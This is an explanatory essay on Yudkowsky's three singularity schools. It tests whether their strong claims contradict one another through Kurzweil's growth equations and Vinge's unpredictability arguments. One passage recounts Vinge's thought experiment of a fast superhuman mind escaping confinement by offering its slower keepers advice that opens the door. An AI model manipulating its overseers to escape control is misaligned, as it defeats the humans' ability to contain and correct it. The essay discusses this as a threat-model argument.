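# The three singularity schools and whether their claims contradict one another

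## The 2007 essay that named three schools

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology produces minds smarter than any human and change becomes faster than anything people have experienced. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam described a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technical progress that seemed to lead towards some "essential singularity" in human affairs. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to such ideas in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wider public in a 2005 book.

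These writers did not all mean the same thing by "singularity". In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2010) counted nine meanings of the term and complained that authors often conflate developments that will probably, but not necessarily, happen together. He also identified three main groupings, which he credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998 and to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007.

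Yudkowsky's version is a blog post of well under a thousand words, *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007). Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian non-profit that studied safe advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's blog archive dates the post 30 September 2007. Three weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had given a talk on the same division at the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007) announced 17 speakers on AI and the future of humanity, and about 600 people came. Yudkowsky was classifying the views of people who spoke at the same conference. Kurzweil had founded it the year before with the institute and the investor Peter Thiel, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, and he joined the 2007 meeting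 by video link.

### The six claims

Yudkowsky gives each school a modest thesis, the core claim, and an ambitious one, the strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | People expect about as much change as they have already seen in their lives. But technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, which makes the recent past a poor guide. | Technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones. Forecasters can therefore say with fair precision when new technologies will arrive and when they will cross key thresholds, such as the creation of AI. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, Alvin Toffler (with a question mark) |
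| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all technology so far. Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and the future that follows will differ in kind from the present. | To know what a smarter mind would do, one would have to be at least as smart. The future after such minds appear is therefore absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology. If technology can make minds smarter than the smartest humans, those minds can improve intelligence again, which closes a feedback loop. | The loop runs away. Progress moves at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

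All three schools center on one event, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, whether through AI, devices that link brains to computers or some other route. Below, "threshold" means that event, and "aftermath" means everything that comes later. "Superintelligence" means a more advanced level of intelligence, a mind far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual work.

Two of the strong claims rest on comparisons. For the event horizon, Yudkowsky uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play them and would be as good at chess as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who knew what a superhuman mind would do would be superhuman. For the intelligence explosion, the comparison is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom goes on to split others. If each improvement in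 intelligence triggers an average of 1.1 more of similar size, a hundred improvements lead to 110, those lead to 121, and the tenth round brings about 259. With an average of 0.9, the tenth round brings only about 35, and the process eventually dies out. The strong claim is that the average is above one. Yudkowsky adds that the growth need not follow a smooth exponential path.

Yudkowsky named the schools, and his labels are not always the words their advocates used. A few years later a writer reused the three headings in an *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction to the problem of making AI friendly to humans, and credited the phrase "event horizon" to Vinge's 1993 essay. A commenter objected that Vinge's essay mentions neither event horizons nor black holes. Another thought that many versions of the singularity are hybrids and gave the example of Kurzweil, whose book includes both AI and doubts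 about prediction close to Vinge's. Yudkowsky is also not a neutral classifier, since he listed himself as an advocate of the intelligence explosion. The claims can still be studied, but two strong claims may contradict each other even when the people associated with them do not.

Yudkowsky calls something a school only if it has separate premises and conclusions. An older definition, from an FAQ by a futurist group called the Extropians, fails this test. It defines the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before progress starts to slow. Yudkowsky asks what would follow from such a moment and finds no answer. The test matters when comparing the schools because their conclusions can contradict one another, while people can define the singularity differently without anyone being wrong.

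### The verdict and its one example

In a single sentence, Yudkowsky calls the schools "logically distinct" and says that the three core claims support each other but the three strong claims "tend to contradict each other".

He does not explain how the claims support one another. Presumably, if technology speeds up its own progress, the threshold will come sooner than a lifetime's experience would suggest, and if the minds that cross it can improve themselves, the world they make will be stranger still. He does give an example of the contradictions, using Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A forecaster might extend the existing trend past the threshold to 2099. From 2007, that makes 46 doublings, or roughly a 70-trillion-fold increase.

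Such a forecaster runs into the other two schools for different reasons. By the strong event horizon claim, nobody is entitled to any figure for 2099, because what happens by then depends on the choices of minds that no human can second-guess. By the strong intelligence explosion claim there may well be a right figure, but this one comes out far too low. Once smarter minds and nanotechnology set the pace, the old two-year rhythm, which human engineers kept up, no longer applies. An illustration from Yudkowsky's Summit talk gives the scale. A mind running a million times faster than a brain would get through a year of thinking every 31 seconds, and at that rate the 92 years from 2007 to 2099 would take about 48 minutes. (Thinking is only one ingredient of progress, and experiments and factories would not speed up by the same factor.)

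The forecaster in the example makes the mistake Yudkowsky describes only by extending the curve beyond the threshold. Someone who used the same curve only to predict when the threshold will be reached would not be making that mistake.

The example covers the conflicts between accelerating change and each of the other two schools, but Yudkowsky offers no argument that the event horizon and the intelligence explosion contradict each other. That contradiction does not follow from the other two, because two claims can each contradict a third and still both be true. An argument for it would have to start from the content of the two claims. It might begin with the fact that "the loop will reach superintelligence" looks like a prediction about the period that the event horizon school calls unpredictable. This is a promising start, but Yudkowsky does not make the argument, and the phrase "tend to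 contradict" is loose enough to remain true if it fails.

Ronald Bailey's (2007) report of the Summit talk for the magazine *Reason*, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, is milder than the essay. It quotes Yudkowsky on the three schools: "They don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other." It does not divide their claims into core and strong or mention contradiction. This is weak evidence that the talk left these points out, since a journalist covering two days of speeches may have omitted them. If the essay is right that the strong claims contradict one another, the quoted sentence can only be about the core claims, because a claim cannot support another that it rules out.

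Other writers have recombined these ideas. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), which cites Yudkowsky's essay, treats acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence as three features of a single idea, common to every careful account of a singularity by the middle of the century. Yudkowsky criticized this sort of blending as "Singularity paste", but the combination is not obviously inconsistent. Its "discontinuity" is close to the strong event horizon claim, since it means people cannot foresee what follows. Its "acceleration", however, is mostly the historical observation that milestones have come faster and faster, which is closer to a core claim and does not by itself commit anyone to forecasts for 2099.

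### Incompatible, independent, in tension

Testing the verdict requires a stricter term than the everyday "contradict." Two claims are incompatible if they cannot both be true, as with "the train leaves at nine" and "the same train leaves at ten." They are independent if the truth or falsity of either leaves open whether the other is true, as with "the train leaves at nine" and "the train has a dining car." They are in tension if one is a reason to doubt the other but both can be true. "The line flooded last night" is a reason to doubt "the train leaves at nine," but trains sometimes leave on time after floods.

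Yudkowsky said at the Summit that the schools neither imply nor require each other. This does not make them fully independent, because one school's claims could still support another's, and his remark alone does not rule out a conflict between them.

A claim that something will happen is compatible with a claim that nobody can predict it. For example, it may rain in San Francisco on 3 May 2099 even if nobody today can predict the weather there on that day. But a person who asserts both that it will rain and that nobody can predict it cannot sensibly claim good grounds for the first. "We can predict the weather on that day" and "nobody can" are incompatible. The strong intelligence explosion claim is about what will happen. The strong accelerating change claim is partly about what forecasters can do, and the strong event horizon claim is wholly about that, so these two contradict each other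 where they cover the same period.

Checking the schools' strong claims in pairs is not enough to show that all three are consistent. Any two of the statements "Ann is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Carl" and "Carl is taller than Ann" can be true together, but all three cannot. The three strong claims could in principle conflict in the same way.

### Three kinds of growth

Whether accelerating change and the intelligence explosion are incompatible depends a good deal on which growth curve each one involves, and people often use the word "exponential" for several different curves. The simplest way to tell the curves apart is to look at their doubling times, meaning how long each successive doubling takes.

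In exponential growth the doubling time stays the same, for instance 12 months every time. Moore's Law in its plain form is exponential, with a longer doubling time. In double exponential growth the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the doubling times get shorter, for instance 12 months, then 6, then 4. These are the first doubling time divided by one, two and three, a pattern that an exact double exponential approaches after its early steps. In hyperbolic growth the doubling times shrink faster still, by a fixed fraction each time, for instance 12 months, then 6, then 3.

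The last two series look almost alike, and anyone who had seen only two doublings could not tell which was under way, but they lead to entirely different futures. The steps 12, 6, 3 and so on add up to 24 months, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings within two years and an infinite value at a definite date. The sum of the steps 12, 6, 4 and so on grows without limit, so the quantity is still finite at every date.

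| Kind of growth | First three doubling times | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 100 doublings | Time for 1,000 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12, 12, 12 months | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| Double exponential | 12, 6, 4 months | about 35 months | about 62 months | about 90 months |
| Hyperbolic | 12, 6, 3 months | just under 24 months | just under 24 months | just under 24 months |

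Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that a common way of modelling self-improving AI leaves out the middle row. Economists often let the speed of progress depend on some power of the current level of ability. In these equations, any growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic, so a modeller who sees growth rates rising will conclude that the curve reaches infinity in finite time. That conclusion no longer follows if the modeller considers a wider range of equations. Kurzweil had already taken the middle position in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He reported that computer speed for a given cost had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, later every two, and by 2001 every year, and he read this as double exponential growth.

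Hardly anybody in this debate expects a real quantity to become infinite. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. Ord expects a hyperbolic model, if it fits at all, to break down before the date when it reaches infinity. Sandberg regrets that the word "singularity" has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assume it must involve a mathematical infinity. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and growth must depart from this pattern by the date in the formula at the latest.

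## Accelerating change: the case for predictable curves

Kurzweil (2005) starts his case for double exponential growth with the way people forecast. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he contrasts an "intuitive linear" view of the future with a "historical exponential" one. People usually expect the next fifty years to bring roughly as much change as the last fifty did. This is a natural mistake, because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line.

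The human genome is one of Kurzweil's examples. In 1990 biochemists had spent a year transcribing it and had finished about one ten-thousandth. At that pace the rest would have taken another 10,000 years, and many doubted the official target of fifteen. But if the finished share doubled every year, the rest would take a little over 13 years, and the project did end slightly ahead of schedule. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil makes the same point about the internet. The general public didn't notice when it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers in two years in the 1980s, but did notice when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same time a decade later.

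Kurzweil thinks that technical progress as a whole also speeds up, and that its rate doubles about every decade. He therefore estimates that the twentieth century amounted to about 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000, and expects about 20,000 such years in the twenty-first. (Doubling every decade adds up to just under 15,000, which is close enough for a rough estimate.) But nobody has a unit for "a year of progress". His argument is strongest for computing, where progress can be measured by the number of calculations per second that a given sum of money buys.

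### How a trend outlives its technologies

Kurzweil calls the mechanism the law of accelerating returns. It has two feedback loops. Methods from one stage of technology help people create the next, so progress speeds up. And as a technology becomes better value, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself rises.

Any single technology still follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as engineers exhaust the method. Kurzweil accepts that Moore's Law is an S-curve, and in 2001 he expected it to end no later than 2019. But he expects new technologies to keep replacing exhausted ones and continue the overall trend. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, and the trend continued through five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors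 and integrated circuits.

Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, explains why a new technology tends to be ready when an old one reaches its limits. As a method matures, research money moves to the alternatives, which often already serve some small market. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then, around 1960, transistors already had a small market in portable radios.

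A common objection to extending exponential trends is that growth uses up its resources, as when rabbits in Australia multiply until food and space run short. Kurzweil replies that technology draws instead on the tools produced in its earlier stages and on the constant variety of human ingenuity and changing markets. He grants that matter and energy can support only so much computing, but puts that limit a couple of centuries away.

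Four successful handovers from one computing technology to the next are decent evidence that a fifth will come, but weaker evidence that it will come on time. If it comes ten years late, every later date on the curve slips. Computing may also be an unusually favorable case. One participant in the discussion of *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* on the forum LessWrong points to transport, where decades of very rapid progress were followed by about four decades with no meaningful progress. A defender of the law can answer that it works best for information technologies, but then it is no longer a law about technology in general.

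### The milestone charts

Kurzweil extends the pattern to the whole history of life. One of his charts plots major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, by how long ago each happened and how long it took for the next one to follow. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten, and the points fall close to a straight line. The next milestone after the origin of life, complex cells, came two billion years later, while the World Wide Web came only 14 years after the personal computer.

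The main objection is that somebody has to choose the events. People also remember recent events better and have better records of them. The Web was an obvious milestone to anyone living in 2005, whereas an equally important change in toolmaking 300,000 years ago may have left no trace. Kurzweil himself remarks in the 2001 essay that very recent experience dominates people's memories, but he uses the point only to explain why they forecast badly.

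He replies that the line does not depend on his own choice of events. He combines fifteen lists of key events, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scatter more, but the trend is the same. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped the events from thirteen lists into 28 clusters and got the same progression.

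This deals with personal taste, but not with a bias that all the compilers share because they were looking back from roughly the same moment. Suppose a compiler wants one entry from each era and picks events from 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes whatever happened in history. His own end points fit this pattern. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and the next event came about halfway between then and now. The personal computer was a little under thirty years old when he wrote, and the Web had appeared about halfway through that period.

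Gaps that shrink by a fixed fraction each time are the mark of hyperbolic growth, so the straight line does not even have the double exponential shape that Kurzweil finds in computing. Worse, the gaps shrink to nothing at the date on which somebody draws the chart. The charts do fit the core claim, since few people doubt that the last 500 years brought more technical change than 500 years of the Stone Age. They give very little support to the strong claim, which needs a line that a forecaster can extend into the future. (Modis has himself argued that innovation is no longer speeding up.)

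### The equations

The strong claim therefore rests mainly on computing. Kurzweil gives it a mathematical form in the appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be the power of computing per unit of cost, and let W be the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

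V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows in proportion to how much already exists, like money at compound interest, so W and V both grow exponentially.

This is already a feedback model, in which better computers add to knowledge faster and more knowledge makes better computers. It has no variable for human researchers, which is odd for most of the period it covers. Kurzweil notes elsewhere that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. In 1910 the knowledge came from people, and calculating machines contributed little. A good fit with the early data therefore cannot confirm that this feedback occurred.

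To get double exponential growth, Kurzweil adds the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially as well:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The solution is W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)), an exponential inside an exponential. All the extra acceleration comes from N, so if spending levels off and N becomes constant, W grows only exponentially.

Kurzweil then looks for a version in which knowledge drives the acceleration by itself. One candidate is dW/dt = W^a, with a above 1, which he notes reaches infinity at a finite date. With a = 2, for example, W is 1 a year before that date, 12 a month before and 365 a day before. He rejects this form because he doubts that knowledge can be infinite in a finite world and because the trends so far match a double exponential. The argument from finite resources shows only that the formula must fail before the final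 date. Growth could follow it for a long way first, and a double exponential would also eventually exhaust a finite universe, so his case against the formula depends mostly on the trend data.

He derives his preferred form from the value of networks. He argues that each user's benefit from a network grows with the logarithm of its size, so the total value of a network of n users is proportional to n log n. By analogy, he writes dW/dt = W + W ln W and gives the solution as W = exp(e^t), which is slightly wrong. Its derivative is e^t exp(e^t), or W ln W, so it solves the equation without the extra W. With that term included, the solution is exp(Ae^t − 1), where A depends on the starting value. The correction changes only the constants, and the growth is still double exponential.

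The choice of n log n matters far more. Bob Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, had proposed that a network's value grows as n². Kurzweil thinks this is overstated, because the internet does not become twice as valuable to him when it doubles in size. If he had used n², the dominant term would have been W², and his model would have reached infinity at a finite date. He extends a claim about the internet to all knowledge of computing only by analogy, and the model's result depends heavily on that analogy.

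### The fitted curve

The appendix also fits a formula to the twentieth-century machines. S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The part of the exponent before the subtraction is 6 in 1900 and 20.4 in 2000, and it goes on growing 3.4-fold per century. The 11 only sets the starting level. Worked out for several years, the formula gives:

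| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | about 4 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | about 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | about 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | about 8 months |
| 2099 | 3.3 × 10^57 | about 4 months |

Kurzweil estimates that a human brain can perform 10^16 calculations per second and that all of humanity, which he rounds to ten billion brains, can perform 10^26. He uses these estimates to predict that a thousand dollars would buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of all humanity around 2049.

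Because the curve is steep, even a huge error in the computing target moves Kurzweil's dates by only a few years, as he points out himself. The appendix gives a second estimate for the brain, 10^19, for a simulation that reproduces the detailed behavior of every neuron. That is a thousand times as much computing, but it moves the first date only from 2023 to 2031.

Errors in the fitted numbers or the type of curve have larger effects. A small change in the fitted numbers greatly changes the quantity predicted for a distant date. If the growth factor per century were 3.3 instead of 3.4, the dates for the brain and for humanity would be only three or four years later, but the figure for 2099 would be about 9,000 times smaller. The type of curve also affects the two dates. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of about 14 months, they would be 2026 and 2066. With a doubling time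 of two years from 2000 onwards, they would be 2044 and 2110.

The fitted curve is also hard to reconcile with the model that is supposed to explain it. In the model, the growth rate rises exactly as fast as spending on computing. A 3.4-fold rise per century is about 1.2 percent a year, so spending should have taken 57 years to double. But Kurzweil describes an industry that grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to revenue of more than a trillion dollars a year by 2005. Either extra money buys much less progress than the model assumes, or something else shaped the curve. The formula may still summarize the data well, but the equations do not explain why the trend should continue.

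For 2099, Kurzweil's formula exceeds anything he predicts in words. Under the formula, $1,000 buys more than 10^31 times the computing power of all humanity, whereas he expects machine intelligence to be "trillions of trillions" of times as powerful as human intelligence by the end of the century, or roughly 10^24. He also differs from the forecaster in Yudkowsky's example, who assumes a doubling every two years. That rate gives 46 doublings by 2099, while Kurzweil's fitted curve gives about 154 over the same period. If an intelligence explosion would make his forecast too low as well, the reason must be something other than a fixed two-year doubling time.

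### Self-improvement as the next handover

A doubling time of eight months, and falling, raises the question of who could do the engineering. Kurzweil considers the objection that progress would have to stop speeding up once it became too fast for people to follow. He agrees that unenhanced humans could not keep up, but answers that machines will take over the design of their successors, which "will enable the trend to continue". He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as today's and thinking a thousand times as fast. For them a year would be like a millennium, and one of the first things they would invent is a way to become even more intelligent.

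Kurzweil accepts the feedback loop at the center of the intelligence explosion school, but he thinks it keeps technology on the curve it was already following. In his view, it is another transition like computing's move from vacuum tubes to transistors, except that this time the part that has reached its limit is the human brain.

Kurzweil's equations show a smooth transition from human to machine research because they leave out the speed of human thought. They assume that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power both before and after machines take over the research, but whether that relationship would stay the same is the point in dispute. If the speed of human thought had been holding progress back, removing that limit might raise the growth rate sharply. Kurzweil gives no reason why machines should supply exactly the acceleration needed to continue the old curve.

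His figures for how much change speeds up differ widely. On the fitted curve, computing in 2099 doubles only about 3.4 times as fast as it did in 2000. He estimates that the rate of technical progress in general doubles every decade, which implies a thousandfold increase over a century. And once scientists are a million times as intelligent and a million times as fast, he expects a century of progress, in today's terms, in an hour. These figures need not contradict one another, since the price of computing is only one part of technology, but "the trend" that self-improvement is meant to continue differs in each case.

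### What the forecasts need, and the 2024 book

The core claim of accelerating change depends only on the feedback and the warning against linear intuition. It would still hold if a new computing technology arrived ten years late or the growth rate rose unevenly, but the strong claim would fail because it includes dates. To predict when AI will arrive, a forecaster also has to explain how hardware will lead to intelligence, and Kurzweil calls computing capacity necessary but not sufficient. In 2001 he thought the most compelling way to obtain the software was to scan the brain and copy its design, using scanners that were also improving exponentially.

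In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil gives a different account of the software. He credits the recent advances in AI to neural networks with many layers. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described this idea to him in 1964, but it became practical only when computing was cheap enough. This is good evidence for one part of Kurzweil's view, that cheaper hardware can turn an old idea into a working technology. It also means that the route he found most compelling did not produce these advances.

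He keeps his main dates of 2029 for a machine that passes a demanding version of the Turing test, by conversing indistinguishably from a human, and 2045 for the singularity. By the singularity he means people merging with AI and expanding their intelligence millions of times over, and he expects AI to become superhuman well before then. He still expects the computing trend to outlast the transistor and still denies that any rate of change will become infinite.

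Kurzweil now describes slower growth in computing power, with less acceleration, than he once did. In 2001 and 2005 he wrote that computing power per dollar was doubling every year and that the doubling time was shrinking. *The Singularity Is Nearer* gives a doubling time of about sixteen months and describes the record since 1939 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth at a steady rate. He writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. His old formula implies a factor of about 220,000 by 2023, so the actual gain was roughly what the formula had predicted for 2019. His figures still imply some acceleration, because combined with his estimate of a 1.6-trillion-fold gain since 1959, they give a doubling time of about 20 months before 2005 and 16 months after it.

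Other evidence on recent years is mixed. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) accounts for new types of chips and cloud computing, and finds that the cost of computing was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. A LessWrong post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, defends the original accelerating curve against analyses that find a doubling time of two or three years. It adds one graphics chip to Kurzweil's old chart and reports an essentially unbroken trend from 1900 to 2023. One chip is weak evidence, and the post concedes that the trend may end there. By the post's estimate, plain exponential growth would make computing about 10 times cheaper between 2023 and 2030, while the accelerating curve would make it closer to 1,000 times cheaper. The falling doubling time is the least secure part of Kurzweil's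 case, and his more distant forecasts depend on it the most.

Kurzweil also seems to claim less for the law of accelerating returns than he once did. In 2001 he applied it to "all of technology". The introduction to his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, states it for information technologies, which become cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. According to one reader's online notes on the book, he limits the law to some technologies. He still expects cheap computing to transform medicine, manufacturing and much else, but the narrower law supports those forecasts only to the extent that computing limits progress in those fields.

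## The event horizon: the case that the future becomes unpredictable

Kurzweil extends his curves past the threshold. Vernor Vinge used the same trend in computer hardware to estimate that the threshold would come between 2005 and 2030, but he did not think anyone could extend the curve beyond it. Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and died in 2024, came to the idea through a story he failed to write.

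### The story nobody could write

In 1966 Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence by a link between its brain and a computer. The obvious sequel was about the first human to get the same treatment. *Vinge law*, a page on LessWrong, reproduces his account of trying something similar, which the editor John Campbell rejected with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

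A character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months to compose, but the author still has to think of every idea the character has. Yudkowsky later turned this into a rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Vinge advised keeping superhuman characters offstage, or showing them as children or in disguise. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) avoids the problem in another way, by being set in a galaxy where the highest possible intelligence decreases towards the center.

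Vinge thought the difficulty extended beyond fiction. He had extrapolated technology in a straightforward way and reached a point where extrapolation stopped working. He wrote that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could, and that people would be in the dog's position when faced with minds greater than their own. The novelist's difficulty is limited evidence about forecasting, because a novelist has to supply particular thoughts and decisions, while a forecaster may want to know something much less detailed, such as whether the new minds will use more energy.

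Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel at an AI conference in 1982, and first published the idea in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the main passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He compared the transition to the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. The black hole image behind Yudkowsky's label therefore comes from Vinge, although he left it out of his better-known 1993 essay.

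### The argument of 1993

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, begins with four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers may build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people. Large networks, together with their users, may wake up as a single superhuman mind. Links between people and computers may become so close that the users count as superhuman. Biologists may find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough.

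He then argues that intelligent machines would speed up change. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would open a gap like the one between humans and other animals. They could also create more intelligent minds even faster, which is the feedback loop of the intelligence explosion school.

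Vinge concludes from this that the old rules will stop applying, perhaps very suddenly. He calls the event a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to stay close to real science, had noticed it first and felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it soon, before humans had even an interplanetary empire. Vinge has "only analogies to point to" for what happens a month or two after the event, and the one he offers is the rise of humankind.

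The argument about pace does not by itself show that the future becomes unpredictable. Bacteria in fresh broth can double every twenty minutes, and a biologist can still predict that there will be about 500 times as many in three hours. Fast change leaves people less time to react, but their models fail only if the new minds do things that the models don't cover. The comparison with animals gives better support for unpredictability. Humans adapt faster than chimpanzees, but they also borrow money and pass laws, which a chimpanzee could not have predicted because it has no concept of loans or laws.

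### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge draws the distinction he needs in the middle of an argument about confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping superhuman machines behind physical barriers or strict rules and examining their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. Vinge calls a mind like this, human in kind but faster, weakly superhuman. He adds that it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. (At a million to one, three weeks outside is about 57,000 years inside.)

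Strong superhumanity is more than faster thinking. Vinge says it is hard to describe precisely, and illustrates it with a dog whose mind runs at very high speed. He doubts that even a thousand years of "doggy living" would give the dog human insight, but allows that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired its mind before speeding it up. The word "strong" refers to this rewiring.

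The claim about unpredictability depends on strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind has only thoughts that a person could have had with more time. Nobody could forecast its next 57,000 years of work, but a person with enough time could learn the results, just as an ancient Roman could have learned modern chemistry without being able to forecast it. In 1998 Vinge applied this distinction to uploads, which are human brains copied into computers and run there. He wrote that uploads in their most conservative form would be only weakly superhuman and "would not become much greater within themselves".

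People might be unable to predict what a strongly superhuman mind would do, or to understand it even after an explanation. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes a 1997 interview in which Vinge imagines bringing Mark Twain to the present by time machine. Twain would understand the modern world after a day or two of explanation, but a goldfish given the same lessons would stay "permanently clueless".

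Vinge's comparison of Twain with a dog concerns what each can foresee, while his comparison of Twain with a goldfish concerns what each can understand once it is in front of them. Neither ability requires the other. Nobody can predict a lottery draw, but anyone can understand the result, and a dog that knows nothing about jobs can predict when its owner will come home. Vinge's word "unknowable" covers both what people can't predict and what they can't understand. His analogies are better support for the claim that people would not understand the aftermath than for the claim that they could predict nothing about it. They also rest on the assumption that some level of intelligence is as far above humans as humans are above dogs, which the comparison with a dog cannot establish.

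### Forecasts from beyond the wall

Although Vinge argues that the future beyond the singularity is unpredictable, he describes some of it. He thinks the best guesses come from considering strong superhumanity, and he expects its minds to communicate at widely varying speeds, some far faster than speech or writing. Pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and a mind's self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Machines of about human intelligence would still have plenty of work, often as components of larger minds. Anyone who wanted to live forever would have to keep growing, because a mind of fixed capacity would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

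In a 1996 essay for a science fiction convention, Vinge imagined a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. He modeled it partly on bacteria, which swap genes so freely that the losing bacteria's solutions stay in circulation, and partly on business corporations, which grow, shrink and break up without many people dying. Minds would combine to work on a large problem and then split into smaller minds, "perhaps of merely human size". Two years later, Vinge attached the essay to his replies to critics as one "possible flavor of unknowability", with a smiley.

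If the aftermath were absolutely unpredictable, he would have had no grounds for these forecasts. They can be partly defended, though, because most of them start from what computers can already do, such as copying and merging files, and concern how the new minds could be built more than what those minds would decide. Similarly, a person could know that a rival company had merged with another without knowing its plans.

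The forecasts also strengthen Vinge's case in a way that he did not spell out. Almost every model of society counts individuals and assumes that each one lasts and has its own interests. If one mind can become a thousand in the morning and merge again by evening, demographers making forecasts for 2099 have no clear unit to count, and neither do economists modeling wages. This gives "our models must be discarded" a fairly exact meaning that doesn't depend on the new minds being too clever for us to follow. It is probably the best argument in the essay, but it shows only that present models would fail. Vinge's own comparison with corporations suggests that other models could replace them, because economists can study firms that merge and split. In his account of "Bookworm, Run!" he had described the singularity as a place where "new models must be applied".

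### The mild form and the strong form

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each before two weeks of open discussion by email. Vinge noticed that while people he talked to usually doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human, these commentators mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

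Vinge answered by reducing his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his claim about unknowability and thought it "still very credible".

Vinge was much less sure of the strong form. Hanson had argued that any mind with human-level thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way, and Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favored the strong form, but he said his reasons depended on assumptions about superhumans, especially analogies with distributed computer systems. Over the previous five or ten years, however, he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part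 of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. Such a creature, which Vinge called "fairly imaginable", would be like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, whose best work happened below awareness, as much human thinking already does.

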